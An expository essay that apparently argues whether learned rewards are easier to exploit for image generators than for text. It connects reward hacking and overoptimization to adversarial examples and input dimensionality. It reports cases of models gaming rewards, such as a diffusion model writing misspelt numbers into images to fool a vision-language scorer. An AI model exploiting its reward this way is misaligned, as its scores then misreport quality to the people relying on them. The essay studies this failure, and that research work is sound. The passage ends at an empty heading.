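# Why learned rewards may be easier to exploit with images than with text

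## Reward models, overoptimization and the claim about images and text

A generator is a model that produces an output, such as an image or a piece of text, from a written prompt. Training on large collections of images or text teaches it to imitate them, which is not quite the same as giving people what they want. Developers therefore often train another network, a reward model, to score outputs the way people would, and then adjust the generator until its outputs score higher. With both language models and image generators, this works well up to a point, after which the score keeps rising while people like the outputs less. One possible explanation is that image generators are more prone to this because images, unlike text, leave room for tiny changes that raise the score without improving the output.

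### How human choices become a score

The usual recipe comes from work on language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed paid labellers a Reddit post with two summaries of it and asked which summary was better. They gathered 64,832 such comparisons and trained a network r that takes a post x and a summary y and returns a single number. If the labeller preferred summary y₁ to summary y₀, the training loss for that pair is

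−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is close to zero when the preferred summary scores well above the other, and it grows with the gap when the order is wrong. A score difference of 2 thus amounts to a prediction that people would pick the higher-scoring summary about 88% of the time. Only differences carry meaning, since adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged.

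Image reward models mostly follow the same pattern. Two widely used models, PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), learned from human choices between pairs of images generated by diffusion models for the same prompt. The aesthetics predictor from LAION, a group that publishes image datasets, learned instead from 176,000 ratings of individual images on a scale of 1 to 10.

Such a score is only a proxy for human judgement. The network has limited capacity and was trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of outputs. The judgements are also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on 73% of a sample of comparisons. Some errors are systematic. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, ranked it higher only 62.6% of the time. On posts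 from a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, gave a summary a higher score about two times in three when the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end.

Image reward models can also miss clear structural faults. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) paired clean images with images for the same prompt that had such faults. The Human Preference Score ranked the clean image higher in 108 of 202 pairs, barely better than chance.

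The gold reward is the standard that the proxy stands in for. Ideally it is human judgement, but people are slow and expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a six-billion-parameter reward model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. Researchers who work on images more often check one reward model against others held out of training. That is a weaker test, because several reward models can miss the same faults. On the 202 pairs, the aesthetics predictor did worse than chance, and ImageReward, the best of the existing models, still scored the faulty image higher 62 times.

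### What reward hacking and overoptimization look like

Reward hacking raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stays flat or falls. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example with images, in which Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, was trained to draw the right number of animals for prompts of the form "n animals". For the reward, a vision-language model described each picture, and a second program scored how closely the description matched the prompt. Stable Diffusion learned the shortcut of writing the number into the picture. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The lettering was enough for the vision-language model to report the requested number.

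Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues measured it on text by training summarizers against one early reward model, from lightly to heavily optimized, and asking labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predicted preference went with lower actual preference. Black and colleagues saw a milder version in images. They trained on ImageReward and checked with the aesthetics predictor, whose score for the prompt "four wolves in the park" began to drop within 25,000 reward evaluations. They did not consider the drop severe or unreasonably fast.

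So overoptimization is not peculiar to images, and the claim can only be about degree.

Papers on image generation also use the term reward hacking for a loss of variety. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, apply it to a generator that ends up making nearly the same high-scoring image every time, which they blame on deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues instead that the collapse follows from the objective itself. If the only goal is the highest average score, the best policy is to produce only the top-scoring outputs, however good the reward model is. That seems right, and it makes lost variety poor evidence of a flaw in the reward. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses the narrower definition, in which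 scores rise while people judge the images to be worse.

### How the two kinds of generator produce an output

A diffusion model starts from an array of random numbers and refines it in steps, 50 of them in the experiments of both Black and Clark. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the current array, given the prompt and the step number, and the sampling procedure removes part of that noise. Many versions then add a little fresh randomness, so each new array is a draw from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction. The last step produces the image or, in Stable Diffusion, the latent, a smaller array that a separate decoder network turns into pixels. Flow-matching models use different mathematics but also turn noise into an image in small steps. The numbers in both kinds of model are continuous, so any of them can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount.

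A language model builds text from a fixed list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token on the list, given the prompt and the text so far. The sampling procedure draws one token and appends it, and this repeats until it draws a token that means "stop". The reward model scores only the finished text. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so the smallest possible edit adds, removes or swaps a whole token. Image generators can also work with discrete tokens. Janus-Pro, the image generator that Hong and colleagues trained, produces visual tokens one after another from a fixed codebook.

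### Three ways to optimize against a reward

The simplest way to optimize against a proxy reward is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs for a prompt, scores them all with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. It leaves the generator unchanged and works with any generator and any reward, but it takes a lot of compute when n is large.

Policy gradient changes the generator's weights. One samples outputs, scores them, and shifts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The method needs the probability of each sampled output and the value of its score, and nothing else about the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues did this for text with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward for drifting away from the original model. Black and colleagues carried the idea over to diffusion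 models by treating every denoising step as a separate decision. Nobody can compute the exact probability of a finished image, but each step is a draw from a known bell curve, so its probability is easy to compute. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), follows the gradient

E[ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇θ log pθ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

where c is the prompt, x₀ the finished image, xₜ the array with t steps still to go, and θ the generator's weights. The reward r enters as a plain number that multiplies the rest.

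Reward backpropagation uses more than the reward model's score. Because the reward model is a neural network, one can also compute how the score would change with each value in the image. Clark and colleagues' method, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), passes this derivative back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights, then adjusts the weights to raise the score. Passing it back through only the last denoising step worked better than passing it through all 50. With the aesthetics predictor as the reward, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO. A survey, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), also reports that methods of this kind are clearly faster. Ordinary text generation has no direct equivalent, because sampling a token interrupts the chain of derivatives.

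All three methods move the distribution of outputs away from the original one, and KL divergence measures how far. Each output of the optimized generator is some number of times more probable than it was under the original generator. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of that ratio over the optimized generator's outputs, measured in nats. It is zero if nothing has changed, and about 6.9 nats if every output that the optimized generator produces has become 1,000 times more probable. For best-of-n, it is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for the best of 16 and about 10 for the best of 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. They plot their results against the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence.

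For diffusion models, researchers have to use the path KL, the sum of the divergences over all denoising steps, which is an upper bound on the divergence between the final images. KL also depends on the optimization method. Stiennon and colleagues found that at the same average proxy reward, PPO and best-of-n gave summaries of similar quality, but PPO had moved further from the starting model. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare amounts of optimization across methods. Some changes to a generator increase KL without affecting either reward, while a very small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour with little increase in KL.

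### The argument and its premises

A very small and well-aimed change is exactly what the explanation for images relies on. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, liken reward hacking in image generators to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a network's output changes greatly while a person sees no relevant difference. On their account, training pushes the generator in directions where small changes to the image bring large gains in score and no real gain in quality. Their argument concerns images alone. With the comparison to text added, it has four premises:

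1. An image allows far more small changes than a text does.
2. The image reward is differentiable in the output, so an optimizer can compute which small change raises the score.
3. Some of these changes raise the score while people see nothing relevant.
4. A generator can learn to produce such changes.

Conclusion: learned rewards are more exploitable for images than for text.

Each premise has some support. For the second, for example, *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) warns that the raw derivatives of an image reward can point towards effective ways of hacking it. But premises 3 and 4 are only about images, while the conclusion compares images with text. It follows only if text has fewer changes of this kind, or if a language model has more trouble learning them. The summaries that scored higher because of a pointless "What should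 I do?" show that text has at least some easy ways to raise a score, although a reader can notice that one.

Hong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Text often comes with verifiable signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whereas rewards for images are mostly imperfect stand-ins for taste. This may well explain part of the difference that practitioners notice. But it compares verifiable rewards for text with learned rewards for images, so it doesn't support the argument above, whose four premises are about learned rewards in both cases.

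### What "more exploitable" could mean

The conclusion is too vague to test until "more exploitable" has a unit, and there are at least three reasonable ones.

One measure is the proxy gain for a given visible change, which is how far the score can rise when an output may change only up to a certain visibility. Kim and Sim's reward sharpness is similar, but it measures how far the score can fall when the image moves by at most a small distance ρ. Distance in pixel values is only a rough guide to what people see, and text has no pixels. A comparison between images and text would therefore have to be based on whether people notice a relevant difference between the original and the altered version.

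Another measure is the gold reward lost at a given KL divergence. To find it, one optimizes an image generator and a language model by the same method, stops both at the same KL, and compares how far each has fallen below its best gold reward. Gao and colleagues fitted curves of gold reward against KL for language models. The comparison is harder for diffusion models because the path KL is an upper bound on the KL between the final image distributions, so it may overstate how much the images have changed.

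The last is the number of training steps until the gold reward peaks. It matters most for deciding when to stop training, and it depends heavily on the optimizer, as the 200-fold gap between DRaFT and DDPO suggests.

The premises can hold on one of these measures and fail on another. Suppose that reward backpropagation brings the gold reward to its peak in a hundredth of the steps that policy gradient needs, but the peak is just as high and occurs at the same KL. Then premise 2 is true and a developer would need to stop sooner, but images would lose no more gold reward than text. Or suppose that every image has thousands of invisible changes that raise its score, but training never finds them because the generator cannot easily produce them. Then the proxy gain for a given visible change would be enormous, but a developer would never see the damage.

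If premise 3 is true and people see nothing relevant in the altered picture, their opinion of it doesn't change. The proxy reward rises while the gold reward stays flat, which is reward hacking but not overoptimization. The gold reward falls only if the picture changes in ways that people notice and dislike, as it does when misspelt lettering appears above the turtles.

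## Adversarial examples and how reward hacking resembles them

Kim and Sim call reward hacking in image generators "a form of adversarial attack". This is a stronger claim than resemblance, because the term has an exact meaning in the study of image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Only some reward hacking fits that meaning.

### What counts as an adversarial example

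Take an image x that a classifier f labels correctly, and add a perturbation δ, a small change to the pixel values. The result is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change (often the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes) and ρ is a fixed bound. The bound is meant to ensure that a person would give both pictures the same label, so that a changed output must be an error. A targeted attack also prescribes which wrong answer the classifier should give. The definition has lasted: *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a paper from 2026, still starts from a real example, a small and carefully chosen change, and a wrong output.

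The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier assign it to a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss for the chosen class. This worked for every image and every network they studied. For AlexNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, the average change needed was 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures in their illustration as ostriches.

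Random changes reduced accuracy far less than adversarial changes did. On images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, yet about half of them still got the right label. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds.

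They also found that adversarial examples transfer between models. Examples made for one small digit classifier caused a 20.3% error rate in another with fewer units, while somewhat larger random noise caused no errors in that second classifier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth is not the cause.

### From classifier to reward model

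People suspected that learned rewards share this weakness before today's image generators existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a learned reward function over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking if it has pathologically high values along even one dimension.

When reward hacking is compared to an adversarial attack on a classifier, the reward model r takes the place of the classifier, and a high score takes the place of the target class. A reward model has no classes, so "wrong output" has to be defined differently. The training loss for comparisons treats a gap in score between two pictures as a prediction of which one people will prefer. If a change to a picture raises its score a lot but people cannot tell the two versions apart, they will choose each version equally often, and the prediction is wrong.

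The attacker becomes the training procedure, whose only aim is to raise the score. The perturbation becomes the difference between the picture that the original generator makes from a given prompt and starting noise and the one that the optimized generator makes from the same prompt and noise. Written out, an attack on a reward model solves

max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of r(x + δ, c)

while reward optimization solves

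max over θ of E[ r(x₀(θ, c), c) ]

where c is the prompt, θ the generator's weights, x₀ the finished image, and E the average over prompts and starting noise. Both push r upwards. Almost everything else differs.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The second formula contains no starting image and no ρ, so nothing in the objective keeps the pictures from before and after training close to each other. A penalty on KL divergence limits how far the distribution of outputs moves, but a few very different pictures can add less KL divergence than a faint change to all of them. Without the bound ρ, there is no reason to expect the changes to be invisible. The optimizer will make whichever change raises the score most easily, whether it is invisible or garish.

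Unrestricted adversarial examples drop the bound, and a generator makes them from scratch. *AdvDiff* (2023) produces them with a diffusion model. Human judgement replaces ρ as the test, so the image must plainly show people one thing while the classifier labels it as another. A great deal of reward hacking counts as adversarial under this wider definition, but the comparison explains less because it no longer involves small changes, which the argument about images and text depends on.

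An attacker computes a new δ for each image and can exploit any peculiarity of that image. Training has to find one set of weights that raises the average score over thousands of prompts, so it favours tricks that work repeatedly, such as writing the requested number into the picture. The closest equivalent in the classifier literature is the universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network when added to many different images. The analogy with adversarial examples is therefore weaker, because many of the weaknesses an attacker could find are too specific to be worth learning. However, a generator with billions of weights can learn different tricks for different kinds of prompt, and it needs to learn very little if the training prompts are few. Once it has learned a trick, it applies the trick to everyone's pictures, whereas a per-image attack affects only one image.

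Finally, the generator has to be able to produce the change. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an agent trained on a learned reward can't feed the reward model any input it likes, as an attacker can, and must instead bring about an adversarial input in its environment. This severely limits a robot in front of a camera, but it limits an image generator much less, because the generator's output is the reward model's input. Still, a diffusion model has learned to produce natural-looking pictures, and one that works in latents can only produce what its decoder can draw, so some pixel patterns that would fool the reward model may be very hard for it to make. Adversarial examples for a reward model probably exist, but that doesn't show that training will find them.

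### Three failures that look alike

At least three failures can give a bad picture a high score, and only one of them is adversarial in the strict sense.

The mildest is selecting on noise. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent random error. Picking the highest proxy score then favours pictures whose error happens to be large and positive. Gao and colleagues worked out the size of the effect for a normally distributed gold reward and normally distributed errors. Of every point gained on the proxy, the expected gain in gold reward is

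Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If the errors have a third of the variance of the gold reward, three quarters of each gain in the score is real. The score overstates the improvement, but the gold reward never falls, and the same is approximately true of any error with small enough bounds. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, so they conclude that either the errors break these assumptions or something else causes the fall.

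Errors in a learned reward might well break it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a score as the goal plus a discrepancy. It finds that when the discrepancy has a heavier tail than the goal, so that very large errors are more common than equally large values of the goal, the two are negatively correlated among the top scores. Selecting for high scores can then make results worse even if nobody has altered an image, so best-of-n sampling from an unmodified generator has the same problem.

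Another failure can occur when a heavily optimized generator produces pictures unlike any in the reward model's training comparisons, so that their scores are extrapolations. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, compares the difference between imperfect correlation and this failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. This failure is harder to anticipate than imperfect correlation, because behaviour can change sharply once optimization goes past the range where the correlation held. There is no limit on how large or visible the change in the picture can be.

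Strictly adversarial behaviour needs something more specific, namely a direction in which a small change to an ordinary picture causes a large jump in score. This is Kim and Sim's diagnosis, and their measure of reward sharpness is an attempt to detect it. (Gao and colleagues also discuss an "adversarial" kind of failure, but they mean a model that actively manipulates the proxy, which is a different idea.)

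In principle, one can distinguish random errors, drift from the original picture, and sharp directions. A second reward model, trained on fresh comparisons of the same kind of picture, will not repeat purely random errors. People can easily see when a picture has drifted far from the original. Sharp directions can be detected with the test that Szegedy and colleagues ran on digits. If there is a sharp direction, a change chosen with the network's derivative moves the output a lot, while random noise of the same size hardly moves it.

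More labels reduce noise, and labels on the optimized generator's own pictures extend the region covered by the reward model's training data. Neither is sure to remove a direction in which a tiny change to a picture changes its score sharply, because the loss depends only on the scores of the training pictures, not on those of pictures very close to them.

Some reward hacks fit none of these. The summarization reward model that undervalued shorter summaries made a systematic error on ordinary text. The vision-language model that read "sixx" above eight turtles arguably described the picture correctly, so the mistake was using its description as a reward.

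### The earlier dispute over classifier guidance

Researchers argued over nearly the same question before training image generators on human preferences became common. It arose over classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021. The generator's weights stay fixed. At each denoising step, a classifier that has learned from noisy images looks at the current array xₜ, and the sampler moves the centre of the next bell curve from μ to

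μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

where y is the class one wants, p(y | xₜ) the probability that the classifier gives it, ∇ the derivative with respect to the array, Σ the variance of the bell curve, and s the strength of the push. A learned score, differentiated with respect to the image, thus steers the picture. The pictures improved on the standard measures.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) pointed out that classifier guidance can be read as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. Guidance may therefore have done well on the standard measures of image quality only because it fooled classifiers, since those measures rely on a classifier too. The Inception score rewards pictures that an ImageNet classifier labels confidently. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID), for which lower is better, compares the distributions of the features that such a classifier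 computes for generated and real pictures.

To find out, they removed the classifier. They trained one diffusion network on labelled images, hiding the label at random some of the time, so that the network could estimate the noise ε with or without a label. When sampling, they replaced the usual estimate with

(1 + w) · ε(with label) − w · ε(without label)

which pushes the picture towards its class by a strength w, using no classifier at all. On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps, a weak push of w = 0.3 cut the FID from 7.27 to 2.43 and raised the Inception score from 82 to 158. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model had an FID of 2.97. A method that cannot be attacking a classifier through its gradient therefore gets the same kind of improvement, and good values on these measures are no evidence of an attack. This does not clear classifier guidance itself, which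 might improve pictures and fool classifiers at once.

At w = 4, one of the stronger settings, the Inception score reached 421 while the FID worsened to 21.5, partly because strong guidance makes the pictures less varied. Such a divergence between two scores is often a sign of reward hacking in image generators, but here it appeared without a classifier gradient or any attack.

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) provides a closer precedent for reward hacking because people judged the results. Nichol and colleagues guided a text-to-image diffusion model with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption and is effectively a learned reward. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score more than classifier-free guidance did, but human evaluators preferred the classifier-free pictures for both realism and match to the caption. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance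 was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model used in the evaluation.

That may be right, but all three failures produce a gap between a score and human opinion, so the comparison cannot distinguish between them. The work of Nichol and colleagues also contains a likely case of extrapolation. Guiding with publicly released CLIP models gave poorer results, which they attribute to the noisy intermediate images, since those models had been trained only on clean ones.

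If guidance suffers because the classifier's output changes sharply in some directions, a classifier without those directions should guide better. Kawar, Ganz and Elad tested this in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) using adversarial training, which alters each training image to fool the classifier and teaches it to give the right label anyway. Their classifier had to handle every noise level, so they added the noise for a random denoising step before attacking each image. They limited the size of the change to 0.5 and used at most seven attack steps. They stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, because full attacks on very noisy images would have overwhelmed the classifier early in training.

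Their reason for expecting a benefit also applies to reward models. An earlier proof shows that one can change a classifier's derivatives arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Ordinary training therefore doesn't ensure that the derivatives point in sensible directions, whereas adversarial training makes the loss depend on them. When the derivatives are displayed as images, those of the robust classifier pick out recognizable parts of the object, while those of the ordinary classifier contain more unintelligible noise.

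They then guided the same diffusion model with each classifier, at the strength that suited it best, and generated 50,000 images with each.

| | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision (realism) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall (variety) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

They also showed people 200 pairs of pictures, each pair made with the same class and random seed, and asked which picture was more realistic and closer to the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier's picture, 32.4% favoured the ordinary classifier's, and the rest indicated no difference.

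So robustness helped only a little. Almost all of the improvement in FID came from guidance with the ordinary classifier, which would be strange if its gradient mostly pointed towards adversarial noise. The gradient may have been useful partly because this classifier was trained on noisy images, which Kawar and colleagues say already makes gradients somewhat more meaningful to people. Reward models trained only on finished pictures lack that advantage, so robustness could help them more.

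*GradCheck* (2024) found that the robust classifier's accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than the ordinary classifier's, and its FID 100 points lower. Most of this gap disappeared when the experimenters gave the ordinary classifier an estimate of the finished image at each step instead of the noisy array, and smoothed its gradient from one step to the next. Its accuracy rose to almost 86% and its FID fell to about 24, both better than the robust classifier's results without these changes. Smoothing alone had barely helped. The gap therefore seems to come more from unfamiliar inputs than from sharp directions around ordinary pictures.

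Kim and Sim cite work by Ho and Salimans and by Kawar and colleagues as evidence that non-robust networks make bad guides. They consider adversarial training impractical for reward models because it would take a more expressive network and many more human labels. Instead, they optimize against a flattened version of the existing reward.

### Directions that people cannot see but that carry information

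Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that an adversarial direction is often a real regularity in the data that people don't perceive, rather than a defect in the network, as assumed so far.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst change within the bound. Useful but non-robust features help on normal images, but an attacker can reverse their correlation with the label by making a tiny change to the image. Training a classifier only for accuracy doesn't penalize it for using them.

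In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. took training images, picked a wrong class for each, and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier assign the image to that class. They then relabelled each image with the wrong class. To a person, the resulting labels look wrong, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They trained a new classifier on this dataset and tested it on normal images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it reached 63.3% accuracy when the wrong classes were picked at random, compared with 95.3% for training on the normal dataset and 10% for guessing.

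Visible features that still leak through might account for a little of that, so the stricter version is better evidence. In that version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so any visible features the classifier learned would lower its test accuracy. It still reached 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained features that really do correlate with the class.

Not everyone fully accepts this conclusion. Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples can have other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights and use no feature of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the non-robust features are, arguing that if they were useful, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial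 Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these features are small parts of things people do recognize, like a cat's whiskers.

Whether a reward model's weakness is a bug or a predictive feature affects whether more data can fix it. Suppose that in the training comparisons people tend to prefer pictures from a newer generator, and that this generator leaves a faint texture in everything it makes. The texture then predicts human choices, so a reward model will learn to reward it even though nobody chose a picture because of it. An optimizer can then raise a bad picture's score by adding the texture. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the texture would predict people's choices in those too.

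Other reward models trained on similar comparisons would probably learn the texture as well. This would undermine the usual check against held-out reward models, although that check has a fair chance of exposing a bug in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer between classifiers in the same way, as the result of different models learning the same features.

The relabelling experiment could determine which kind of weakness a given reward model has. Researchers would perturb pictures until their scores rise, label the perturbed versions as preferred, train a new reward model on those labels alone, and test whether it predicts real human choices better than chance.

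## How many small changes an image allows and how many a text allows

An image allows far more small changes than a text does, and a network adds up their effects. An image consists of hundreds of thousands of numbers, and shifting each one by an amount nobody would notice can change the output a lot if all the shifts push it in the same direction.

### Why tiny changes add up

The classic version of this argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. It starts with the simplest kind of network, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If w₁, …, wₙ are the weights and δ₁, …, δₙ the changes to the n inputs, the output moves by

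w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Suppose no input may change by more than e. To raise the output as much as possible, one adds e to every input with a positive weight and subtracts e from every input with a negative weight. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the output rises by

e · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. The limit e stays the same however many inputs there are, so a larger input allows a larger total effect from changes that are individually just as small.

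Random changes mostly cancel out. If each input goes up or down by e on a coin toss, the average effect is zero and a typical effect is about e · m · √n, provided the weights are similar in size. Matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight therefore moves the output about √n times as far. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 colour values, three per pixel, so the factor is about 887.

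The factor is 28 for the 28 × 28 digit images that Szegedy and colleagues attacked. This roughly fits their finding that random noise did less damage than much smaller adversarial changes.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are nearly linear because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easy to train. If so, an attack should need only a single step, which computes the derivative of the classifier's loss with respect to each input value and moves that value by e in whichever direction increases the loss. On handwritten digits, with brightness running from 0 to 1 and e = 0.25, this attack produced an error rate of 99.9% in a network with one layer and 89.4% in a deeper one. Training the deeper network on digits with random changes of the same size only reduced its error rate on attacked digits to 86.2%.

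"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested different distances along the chosen direction of change and found wrong labels over a wide, continuous range. This contradicts the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. The paper concludes that the direction matters more than the exact point, which would explain why universal perturbations work across many images. A generator could learn one such direction and use it in every picture.

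*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrects part of the derivation. The typical weight m shrinks as n grows, because networks usually start training with weights of about 1/√n to keep signals at the same strength from layer to layer. The aligned change then moves the output by about e · √n instead of e · n, and a random change has about the same effect at any image size. The ratio between the two is still √n, so the factor of 887 does not change.

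Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, at the start of training, vulnerability grows as √n for nearly all common feedforward architectures. In their experiments, the dependence on image size persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, but strongly penalizing large derivatives weakened it and eventually removed it. They found that derivatives were much better behaved on training images than on test images, and suggest that networks may return towards their initial, vulnerable state outside the training set. If that applies to reward models, making one robust on its training comparisons might do little to protect it on the unfamiliar images that a heavily optimized generator produces.

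### Whether size itself is the cause

Larger images seem easier to attack. The most careful test so far is by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. Earlier experiments often enlarged small images, which adds pixels but no detail, or compared different datasets. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank high-resolution pictures of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so that the same pictures existed at every size. They trained 192 networks in all, with separate classifiers for each size and several architectures and defences. For each network, they measured the smallest mean squared change to the pixels that fooled it on 90% of the pictures.

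That number generally fell as the pictures grew. One classifier tested was a small network on top of CLIP's features, similar in design to LAION's aesthetics predictor. For this classifier on the seed pictures, with colour values between 0 and 1, it fell from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 pixels to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ at 400. To fool the classifier, a typical colour value had to move by about a third of one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file at 64 pixels, and about a tenth of a level at 400. If the changes are spread evenly, rounding to whole levels would erase most of them, so some of these attacks may work only on unrounded numbers.

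A tenfold fall is smaller than the linear model predicts. If the output moves by e · √n, the required e² should be inversely proportional to n, so it should fall 39-fold between a 64×64 image and a 400×400 one, which has 39 times as many values. Adversarial training reduced the fall further, to a factor of 5.7.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong answer. These needed only slightly larger changes than untargeted attacks, and the difference shrank as the images got larger. Targeted attacks are more relevant to reward models because an optimizer must raise the score, not just make it wrong.

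*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) resized images and found that robustness mostly fell as the images got larger. With all attacks except one, it also fell when the images became very small, so reducing the number of pixels did not always help.

Some theorists make the stronger claim that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions. Their proofs use concentration of measure, a property of some high-dimensional spaces. If probability is spread smoothly enough over such a space, nearly every point lies close to any region that holds at least half of the probability. If this held for images, then for any classifier, nearly every image would lie close to one that the classifier gets wrong, and no amount of work on reward models could remove the problem.

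But real images don't seem to meet the condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew a box around all the pictures of a class, lined up with the directions in which they vary most, and measured how its volume shrinks as the number of dimensions, n, grows. They write the volume as e^(−λn), where e is here the base of natural logarithms. For the seed pictures, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the fraction of the space that each class occupies shrinks rapidly. At these values, one of the best-known theorems gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which is uninformative. The estimate is rough because they needed dozens of altered copies of each picture to get enough data.

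This doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists, because the classes must be far enough apart as well as tight. But it does remove the argument that dimension alone makes the weakness inevitable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the weakness to the networks instead. They argue that a higher resolution should help a classifier because it carries more information about the picture.

A network can also have many inputs without being confidently wrong when attacked. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network whose units respond only to inputs close to a learned point. It misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with an average confidence of 60.6% on normal digits. It had as many inputs as the networks that were confidently wrong. Such networks are not a practical fix, because they generalize poorly and the deeper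 versions that resisted attacks had high error even on their training data. But the result suggests that a reward model could in principle give unfamiliar inputs a low or neutral score.

The linear account is probably a decent approximation for small changes but a poor description of what the network computes. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of their input space, with a different slope in each region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the path from an ordinary image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many of these regions, more than a path in a random direction does. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear account, which assumes that the network is linear around the image. I think that goes too far if neighbouring regions have similar slopes, because crossing many borders would then change little. Simon-Gabriel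 and colleagues found that predictions from the slope at the original image closely matched the measured damage.

### Counting the choices

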